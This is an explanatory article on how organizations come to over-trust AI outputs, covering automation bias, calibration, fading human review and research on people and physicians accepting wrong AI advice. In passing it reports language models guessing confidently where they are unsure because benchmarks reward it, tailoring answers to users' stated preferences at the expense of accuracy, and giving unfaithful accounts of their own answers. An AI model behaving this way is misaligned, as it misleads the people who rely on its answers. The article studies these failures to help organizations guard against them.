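# Epistemically fragile AI outputs in organizations: overconfidence, blind automation and post hoc rationalization

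## What makes an AI output epistemically fragile

An AI output, such as an answer, score, forecast or recommendation, is epistemically fragile when it may be wrong without its users noticing, because they have neither tested the system's reliability nor seen what supports the result. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and the grounds for it. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, and researchers have other names for parts of the problem. Organizations encounter such outputs in ordinary work, for example when a hospital installs software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, a consultancy drafts a report with a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it), or a programmer accepts code from an AI agent that plans and carries out a task by itself.

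Fragility depends on both the output and the people who rely on it. The same sales forecast is fragile in an office where nobody knows its track record, and much less fragile in one where someone has compared last year's forecasts with last year's sales.

### Wrong and fragile are different things

Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot how long a client has to appeal, reads "28 days" and files on day 27. Even if 28 days is correct, the answer is fragile, because it would have looked just as good if the limit were 21 days, and the clerk would have filed too late. An output can also be wrong without being fragile. For example, a spreadsheet that shows an error message where the total should be will mislead hardly anyone.

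Epistemic fragility is related to what philosophers call "warrant", the quality of the support behind a belief. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) applies this idea to AI recommendations, where warrant still comes in degrees and is still distinct from truth. The paper draws on Robert Nozick, who asked in 1981 whether a person would stop believing something in slightly different circumstances where it was false.

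*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 programmers completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct. Sometimes it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. In other cases the checks failed and a comment pointed to the fault. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Even so, in 43 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants submitted the code without fixing the fault, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

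Participants went beyond the compulsory check in all but six of the 71 tasks, but often what they did could not have exposed the fault. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Correct code and silently defective code passed the same checks, so anyone who stopped there had no better grounds for accepting the correct code than the defective code. This was a small laboratory study, and one participant remarked that the tasks felt low-stakes. People may well check code more carefully when it will send out real bills.

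### Two grounds for trust

Validation means testing a system's outputs against results that are already known or observed later, in the setting where people will use the system. Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out how a system actually produced an output. A system can have either one without the other.

A hospital might run a neural network on 5,000 of its past chest X-rays and find that 97% of the readings match diagnoses that later tests confirmed. The network is then validated, but it isn't interpretable if nobody can say what in an image led to a given reading. A clinic might instead use a paper score sheet that gives two points for age over 65 and one for smoking, and refer anyone with three points to a specialist. The sheet is interpretable because every nurse can retrace the result, but if nobody has followed the patients to see whether high scorers were ill,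 it is unvalidated and may be useless. People who write rules for AI disagree about whether validation or interpretability should count for more.

Validation takes more cases than intuition suggests. Lijo (2026) shows in *Counting the Bandages* that if *k* audited outputs contain no errors, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), which is roughly 3/*k* for large *k*. Ten correct answers in a row are therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 audited outputs, all error-free and on the same kind of task.

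Even a good track record shows only how a system performed under past conditions. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system may make a confident but wrong prediction of low cancer risk when a case differs from its training data. Users of general-purpose models start with little evidence of either how an output was produced or how reliable it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Buyers who want to know how often such a model errs on their own work will usually have to measure it.

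### What speed and polish change

Lijo has a thought experiment about two analysts who must each write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a task that takes ninety minutes by hand. Both get the same AI draft. One checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Measured only by time, the second analyst did far better, but passed two wrong figures on to whoever uses the brief.

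Writing used to take long enough that people did some checking along the way. Someone copying a figure out of a filing, for example, had at least looked at the filing. When AI does the writing, checking becomes a separate task that people can skip. Agents make this problem worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents produce intermediate steps and results faster than users can meaningfully review them.

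Readers could once treat a clear, well-organized memo with references as a rough sign that the writer had spent time with the material. Such a memo never proved that the work was sound, but it was hard to fake. A language model produces the same polish whether or not the content is right, even when it hallucinates, meaning that it presents false content, such as an invented event or reference, as fact. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Doubts expressed in a first draft can also disappear as the document moves up an organization. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "uncertainty laundering", in which a weakly supported output becomes a polished document that no longer shows how weak the support was.

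It is not certain how much fluency alone adds to people's trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that confident language makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, but that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a person or a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right, the calibration is perfect. If only 70 are right, confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 percentage points, which is overconfidence. A single wrong answer can't show overconfidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster at 90% confidence also expects to be wrong one time in ten. To detect it, someone has to record and score many answers.

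A well-calibrated source can still be inaccurate. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is often wrong, but its users know how much checking to do. Confidence that barely differs between right and wrong answers doesn't help users tell which ones to check. In the first round of the coding experiment, participants' confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not.

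Kasneci and Kasneci extend the idea from stated confidence to behaviour. They use "calibration debt" to mean a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence warrants. They argue that each satisfactory use raises reliance a little, while severe failures are too rare to lower it again, so people may first notice the mismatch in a case that matters. They present this as a perspective, with a schematic curve but no measurements, and research on older diagnostic aids gives some reason for caution. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes that research as showing that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. An organization therefore cannot assume whether its own staff will rely on a system too much or too little.

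### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, takes its formal definition from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes commission errors from omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, and an omission error is overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. Overreliance is the plainer word for accepting AI output when it is wrong.

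In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both errors at once. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients. For each patient, one of the listed medicines was dangerous. In some scenarios, software gave correct alerts. In others, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The rest had no software. The students could always consult a drug reference, and they knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong.

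| Software | Dangerous medicine missed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Working alerts helped enormously, and a hospital would be foolish to remove them because of the bottom row, where students with a faulty aid did much worse than students with no aid. The experimenters made the software fail far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and their subjects were not yet doctors, so the percentages should not be applied to a ward. Omission errors are harder for an organization to find afterwards than cases where someone obeyed a false alert, because an alert that never appeared leaves no entry in a log.

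### How review fades as a tool improves

In an illustrative example, a tool makes 10,000 proposals and errs in 5% of them, or 500. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors, or 200, and 300 pass. A better version then errs in 1% of proposals, or 100. The reviewers, who now seldom find anything, catch 10% of those errors, and 90 pass. If every error does equal harm, total harm has fallen by 70%, but review has become nearly useless. Reviewers used to find an error in every 50 proposals and now find one in every 1,000. Without any review, 100 errors would pass instead of 90.

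Fewer people come to harm while the tool's error rate stays low. But if the rate returns to 5%, perhaps because a new kind of case has started to arrive, reviewers who still catch only one error in ten will miss 450, which is 50% more than at the outset. The organization's records will still show that a person checked every one.

A catch rate of 40% is not pessimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and only 29% of the smallest ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors.

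There is no direct measurement of the drop from 40% to 10%, but research on visual search makes some drop likely. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers at 1% prevalence that were found at 50% prevalence. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added known targets to a search task. Students then found more of the rare real targets, though the benefit was largely limited to those that resembled the added ones. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, software drew boxes around letters, and participants accepted more of its false detections as its overall accuracy rose. Whether these findings apply to a lawyer reading a contract summary is an open question.

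Lijo attributes the decline to a trade-off rather than fatigue. In his model, a worker weighs time spent checking against time lost to missed errors. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes. Checking then saves time only if the tool's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best policy lets errors through in about 0.85% of outputs, whatever the tool's error rate. So this worker should catch about 83% of errors when the tool errs in 5% of cases, but only about 15% when it errs in 1%. A falling catch rate can therefore be sensible, provided the worker is right about the error rate.

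Workers who overestimate a tool's accuracy finish sooner but cost more in the end. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, with no human subjects, by telling it that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs sent out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%.

### Three failures and how one leads to another

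Overconfidence is a fault in what people believe. Blind automation is a fault in procedure, where AI outputs become decisions without a check that could stop a wrong one. Post hoc rationalization is a fault in how people later explain a decision or an answer, when the reasons they give are not what produced it.

A hypothetical housing office can illustrate overconfidence, blind automation and post hoc rationalization. Its caseworkers use a model to rank applicants. After some months without apparent problems, they become overconfident, believing the ranking is nearly always right though nobody has checked it against anything. The manager sees little point in long reviews and cuts the time for them, so caseworkers now approve the top of the list with a click, which is blind automation even though each decision has a person's name on it. When a family appeals a refusal, the caseworker doesn't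 know why the model ranked them low and asks a chatbot to draft reasons from the file. The three sensible paragraphs it produces are a post hoc rationalization, since they played no part in the refusal. The next person to open the file reads them as evidence that the ranking was sound, which raises confidence in the model again.

Each failure can also occur alone. An employee with a quota may pass on outputs that he distrusts. A committee that has already chosen a supplier may ask AI only to justify the choice. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, accept or weight evidence so that it supports what one already believes, contributes much to this second case. A language model makes such justification easy because it will usually supply arguments for whichever side the user asks about, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such systems often give answers that reflect a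 user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. The model's reasons may be good, but they are not a faithful explanation, which reports what actually determined a decision or output. A model's account of its own answer can also be unfaithful.

### From control rooms to fluent text

Much of this problem predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and flight decks, where computers took over routine control and a human operator watched for trouble. People cannot effectively monitor a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that engineers install a computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot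 check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. Operators also lose skills they don't practice, so the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge also held that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The coding experiment supports this, at least in the short term. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, though those 11 tasks came from only six people.

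Research on automation bias grew out of aviation and later moved into medicine. Recent writers have turned to text. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operator, who had too little to look at, someone reviewing generated prose has plenty, and all of it looks reasonable. Kelly (2025), in *The Epistemic Suite*, argues that readers in this position stop assessing reasons and instead accept a confident tone, a tidy structure and a citation in place of justification.

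Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and users get "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment." They trace it to the move from search engines to generated answers. Search engines returned lists of documents and left people to compare them and decide which to believe, whereas a language model returns one fluent answer that no longer shows the disagreements between sources. They also make the much more contestable claim that language models track only patterns in text and form no beliefs or models of the world. Even if that claim is wrong and a model understands the world very well, users who only read its answers cannot tell the good ones from the bad.

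## An experiment in which AI answers made people surer and less accurate

Two of the researchers who described "Epistemia" have since tested whether the mere availability of an AI answer stops people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence*, a machine-written summary on the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that AI answers cut people's willingness to admit ignorance from 44% to 3% and their accuracy from 27% to 9%, while making them more than twice as confident. These figures are all in the paper, but they come from different groups of participants. The summary also omits that the researchers chose questions the AI nearly always got wrong.

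### Six questions about films

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the pet that Asenath keeps in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. They could always leave an answer blank or write "I don't know". The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun, but participants never saw its name.

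The researchers picked details too minor to appear much in online text, because they expected the model to invent answers to such questions. In Study 1a participants could query the model live, but about one request in ten failed. In the other four studies they saw stored answers instead, drawn at random from three per question. Depending on the draw, Asenath's pet was a monkey, a falcon or a dove. (It is a cat.)

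The paper describes all 18 stored answers as incorrect, but at least one was correct. That answer was that the turtle in *Momo* is green, and "green" is on the researchers' own list of acceptable answers. Another was that the *Beckham* team wears white shirts with blue trim, and "white" alone would have counted. The AI was therefore right on one or two of the 18 answers, or 6% to 11%.

Other models would have done far better. In July 2026, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed to name the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often answered the other questions correctly. The experiment therefore measures how wrong advice affects people, not how AI affects accuracy on average, which the researchers say they never aimed to measure.

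### What happened to the answers

In Studies 2 to 4, the researchers also varied whether mistakes cost money. Half of the participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Study | Said "don't know": without AI | With AI | Correct: without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
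| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall from 44% to 3% comes from Study 1b, which had 310 participants. The fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% combines all participants in Studies 2 to 4 who had no money at stake. Only Study 2 asked about confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With AI, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 among participants with no money at stake and from 37.7 to 73.5 among those with money at stake. "Don't know" answers were already rare in that study, at 17% without AI, perhaps because asking people how sure they are encourages them to guess.

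The share of correct answers fell by well over half, from about 28%. It would have stayed the same if the AI had only persuaded people to answer instead of saying "don't know", so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. The AI also affected people who had not asked for its advice. In Study 4, its answer appeared automatically beside each question, as summaries now appear above search results, and people still almost stopped answering "don't know".

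The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that money "barely helped". That fairly describes its effect on admissions of ignorance, which rose by only about six points among AI users in Studies 3 and 4 and hardly at all in Study 2. But money did make people more careful about the AI. In Study 3 they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and in Study 4 the share of correct answers rose from 7% to 14%. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on "don't know" answers, but none of the three studies supported this.

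Even so, under the ten-cent rule, a person with AI lost about 38 cents over six questions at the average rates in Study 2, while a person without it lost about 7 cents. Someone who answered "I don't know" to all six would have lost nothing.

### How overconfident were they?

In Study 2, people who had neither AI nor money at stake were almost perfectly calibrated by the usual measure. Their average confidence was 29.6, and 27.6% of their answers were correct. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and 10% of answers were correct, a gap of 66 points. The comparison is rough because it's not obvious what a confidence rating means when the answer was "I don't know".

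A more serious objection to reading the 66 points as a measure of poor human judgment is that the researchers had removed nearly all the questions on which trusting a chatbot leads to the right answer. Someone who has found over the years that chatbots get about three in four film questions right has good reason to be 75% confident in the next answer, and would be well calibrated over an ordinary mix of questions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

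The participants had no sign that these questions were unusual. In one stored answer, Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500, described as "a notable part of her character's practical and resourceful nature". Her car is an Alfa Romeo in another answer and a 1960 Fiat in the third. The three stored answers contradict one another for all six questions. Anyone who had seen all three would have known that something was wrong, but each participant saw only one.

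Older research on advice found that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, less than would serve them best. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a recent study in which people also underused good suggestions. This experiment may have differed because people may hold on to their own view more when they have one, and hardly anyone has a firm opinion about the figurehead on a cartoon pirate ship.

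### What the model's wording leaves out

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these carry some information about whether its chosen answer is right. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information fails to reach users. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each person judged 40 questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

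When a correct and an incorrect answer were paired at random, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence ratings were higher for the correct one only 59% to 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When participants misjudged the models on the multiple-choice questions, they mostly trusted them too much. The researchers had chosen questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and as a result the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, so here too the overconfidence would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

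Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations were about 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident after reading longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They gave the correct answer the higher rating 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest version. A manager who asks for a fuller justification may therefore become more confident in an answer without being better able to judge whether it is correct.

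People's ratings of the model's answers moved closer to the truth when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" accompanying low-probability answers and "I am sure" accompanying high-probability ones. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses in which wording and probability happened to match. Yet the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Most knew little about the subjects, so knowing that an answer was doubtful was of limited use in finding a better one. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions.

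People with some judgement of their own can gain more from AI advice. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 participants made decisions before and after seeing an AI's advice, and were right 55% of the time on their own. One AI was right in 66% of cases but showed the same confidence whether it was right or wrong, and the people it advised reached 67%. Another was equally accurate but almost always more confident when it was right, and its users reached 78%. Users of a third AI, which was right only 55% of the time but had equally informative confidence, also reached 78%. Each group had just over 20 people, so the exact numbers may not replicate. Still, an organization that chooses a model on accuracy alone could choose the less useful one.

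Polished writing can also hide a lack of support. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 outputs that models produced for decisions such as whether an approaching object is a ship. On a five-point scale, the outputs averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for qualities like plausibility and practical usefulness, but only 2.43 for showing their assumptions, sources or reasoning. These averages are weak evidence because the raters disagreed so much. Their agreement scored between 0.04 and 0.23 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

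### Judging one's own work with AI

Film questions come one at a time, but at work people more often have to judge a whole piece of work they did with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. In the first study, 246 participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every problem. On average, they solved 13.0 and believed they had solved 16.5.

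In the second study, people overestimated themselves by almost the same amount with ChatGPT as without it, which suggests that AI did not cause their overconfidence. The study promised its 452 participants a bonus for accurate self-assessment and included a group without AI. That group solved 9.7 problems on average and estimated that it had solved 13.6. The ChatGPT group solved 3.6 more problems, for an average of 13.3, and estimated 17.1.

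The participants had also misjudged the tool. After the first study they guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems. In repeated runs it averaged 13.65, slightly more than they had scored with its help. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. People who understood the technology better tended to be worse at judging their own scores, though the correlation was small. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question.

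Overestimation isn't universal either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-item final test and on average guessed too low, by 0.93 items in the group without AI and by 0.53 in the group with AI alone. The differences between conditions could be due to chance. Whether people overrate themselves seems to depend on the task, and none of these studies supports a general rule that using AI inflates people's opinion of their own work.

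### Why a model answers when it is unsure

If Step 3.5 Flash had replied "I don't know" to the film questions, people would have had no wrong advice to follow. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces guessing to two stages of a model's development. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. It can learn spelling and grammar because they follow recurring patterns. Strangers' birthdays and obscure film details follow no such pattern, so if a birthday rarely or never appears in the text, the model can only produce something that looks like a birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this mathematically. They turn a language model into a classifier by counting a sentence as valid if the model gives it a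 probability above some threshold. The classifier will misclassify some sentences, and the model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate. In a simplified setting, it follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training is meant to correct such errors, but developers compare models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The paper compares models to students taking an exam graded the same way.

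If a model has probability *p* of being right, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer loses *L* points, the expected score for guessing is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). Abstaining scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if more than this sure | Expected score from guessing when 30% sure | When 80% sure |
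|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

With no penalty, even a wild guess is better than silence. The ten-cent rule in the film experiment corresponds to a penalty of 1.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

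A simple remedy was to have the model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason to leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised scores for every model at every penalty. The usual scoring can therefore favour the less reliable version of a system. The experiment doesn't show how much of today's hallucination would disappear if the benchmarks changed, because testing that would require training models under the new rules.

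OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, but still does so. Newer models can know more and still guess too often. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered a record 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but had a "hallucination rate" of nearly nine in ten. That rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right and about 38 wrong, and declined about five. With one point for each correct answer, it would score about 19 if each wrong answer lost one point, and about −57 if each lost three. Developers have since released stronger models, and GPT-5.5's rate may not hold for the models of late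 2026.

### From confidence ratings to decisions at work

The film experiment randomly assigned who saw the AI's answers, so those answers must have caused the drop in "don't know" responses. It is much harder to say how large the effect would be in an office. The participants had no professional knowledge, unlike the doctors in other studies who were given wrong diagnostic advice. They also answered only for themselves, whereas at work an answer often passes through a colleague who may present it as more certain than it is. The slider recorded how sure participants were, but someone who is 76% sure of a figure may still look it up before sending it to a client. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether their participants checked anything elsewhere.

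The small payments made people more careful. Mistakes at work can cost far more than ten cents, but these larger stakes don't guarantee that people will take the same care. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a reporter covering AI who lost his job for publishing quotes that an AI had invented. It also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers, in which the main reason for not validating AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

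A manager who counts finished reports but never counts wrong ones scores staff much as the benchmarks score models. An employee who writes "I could not confirm this figure" gains nothing and may look slow, so the sensible choice is to pass on the AI's best guess, however unsure the employee is.

An organization can run its own test without waiting for better studies. It could take 100 past tasks whose answers it now knows, let a random half of its staff use the AI, and have everyone record an answer or "don't know" along with their confidence. Unlike the film questions, these tasks would contain the organization's normal mix of easy and hard cases, so the results would show how often the tool is wrong on that mix and whether the staff can tell when it is.

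## Doctors given wrong diagnostic advice

Unlike the participants in the film experiment, doctors have years of training that can help them recognize a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences had 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnose invented patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower than the rest.

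### The trial in Pakistan

Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations and 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Everyone could use ordinary medical references and was free to ignore ChatGPT. The trial's registry record, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

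Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. For each case, participants listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and up to three next steps. Each correct item earned at most one point. Participants also named the diagnosis they thought most likely, which earned 18 points if it was the most accurate, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and 0 if it was wrong.

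| | Unaltered advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Both gaps are somewhat larger with the statistical adjustment than they would be by simple subtraction. The overall gap would probably also have been smaller under the scoring in the researchers' earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). That scheme gave the best top diagnosis only two points, as many as a correct next step, and the errors hurt the top diagnosis more than the rest of the answer.

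However, the averages include cases where the advice was sound. If the planted errors did no harm in the other three cases, scores fell by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the drop among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points. These are rough estimates, not trial results, but they suggest how much a wrong recommendation can lower the score of a doctor who reads it.

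Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors whose AI advice was wrong half the time did worse than they would have done without AI. It also doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice, because the researchers chose the error rate.

The same team later tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the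 benefit could be very small or quite large. The benefit may also depend on the errors being planted, because three other models can easily detect a mistake that a researcher inserted but might share one that ChatGPT made by itself.

### Counting changes of mind

To measure how often wrong advice leads doctors to give up a correct diagnosis, researchers record each person's judgement before and after showing the advice. A difference in accuracy between two groups shows that wrong advice does harm, but not how often this happens. Researchers call a change from right to wrong a harmful switch and a change from wrong to right a helpful one. The change in accuracy is the number of helpful switches minus the number of harmful ones, divided by the number of decisions.

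In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how AI advice affected the answers of 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after seeing the one given by an AI system called CORA, along with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one 110 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. Only one physician did worse overall after seeing the advice.

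Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that CORA had simply made the doctors better. Yet in 23 decisions a doctor who had been right ended up wrong. The published counts make it possible to work out what happened in each situation:

| Doctor at first | CORA | Decisions | Doctor right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
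| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Doctors abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were initially right and CORA was wrong. In 15 of those 17, the doctor had judged that a cited passage supported CORA's answer. The other six harmful switches occurred when CORA agreed with the doctor's correct answer, so bad advice can't explain them. Some people change their minds when asked twice, which may also account for some of the helpful switches. Chanda and colleagues can't say how many because their study had no group that reconsidered without AI.

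Automation bias can look rare or common in the same data, depending on the denominator. Doctors switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 3% of all decisions, but in 35% of the 48 decisions where such a switch was possible. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses the broader denominator in a study of medical experts who estimated whether a percentage measured in tissue samples was above or below 25%. It reports that they switched from right to wrong in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They switched from wrong to right only 29 times, so on this measure the advice left them slightly worse off.

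In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, physicians made 1,680 diagnoses before and after getting help from a language model. They made 435 helpful switches and no harmful ones, and accuracy rose from 48% to 74%. The physicians may have been good at spotting bad advice, or the model may have seldom been wrong about the patients they had already diagnosed correctly. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of when the model was wrong, as well as a count of switches.

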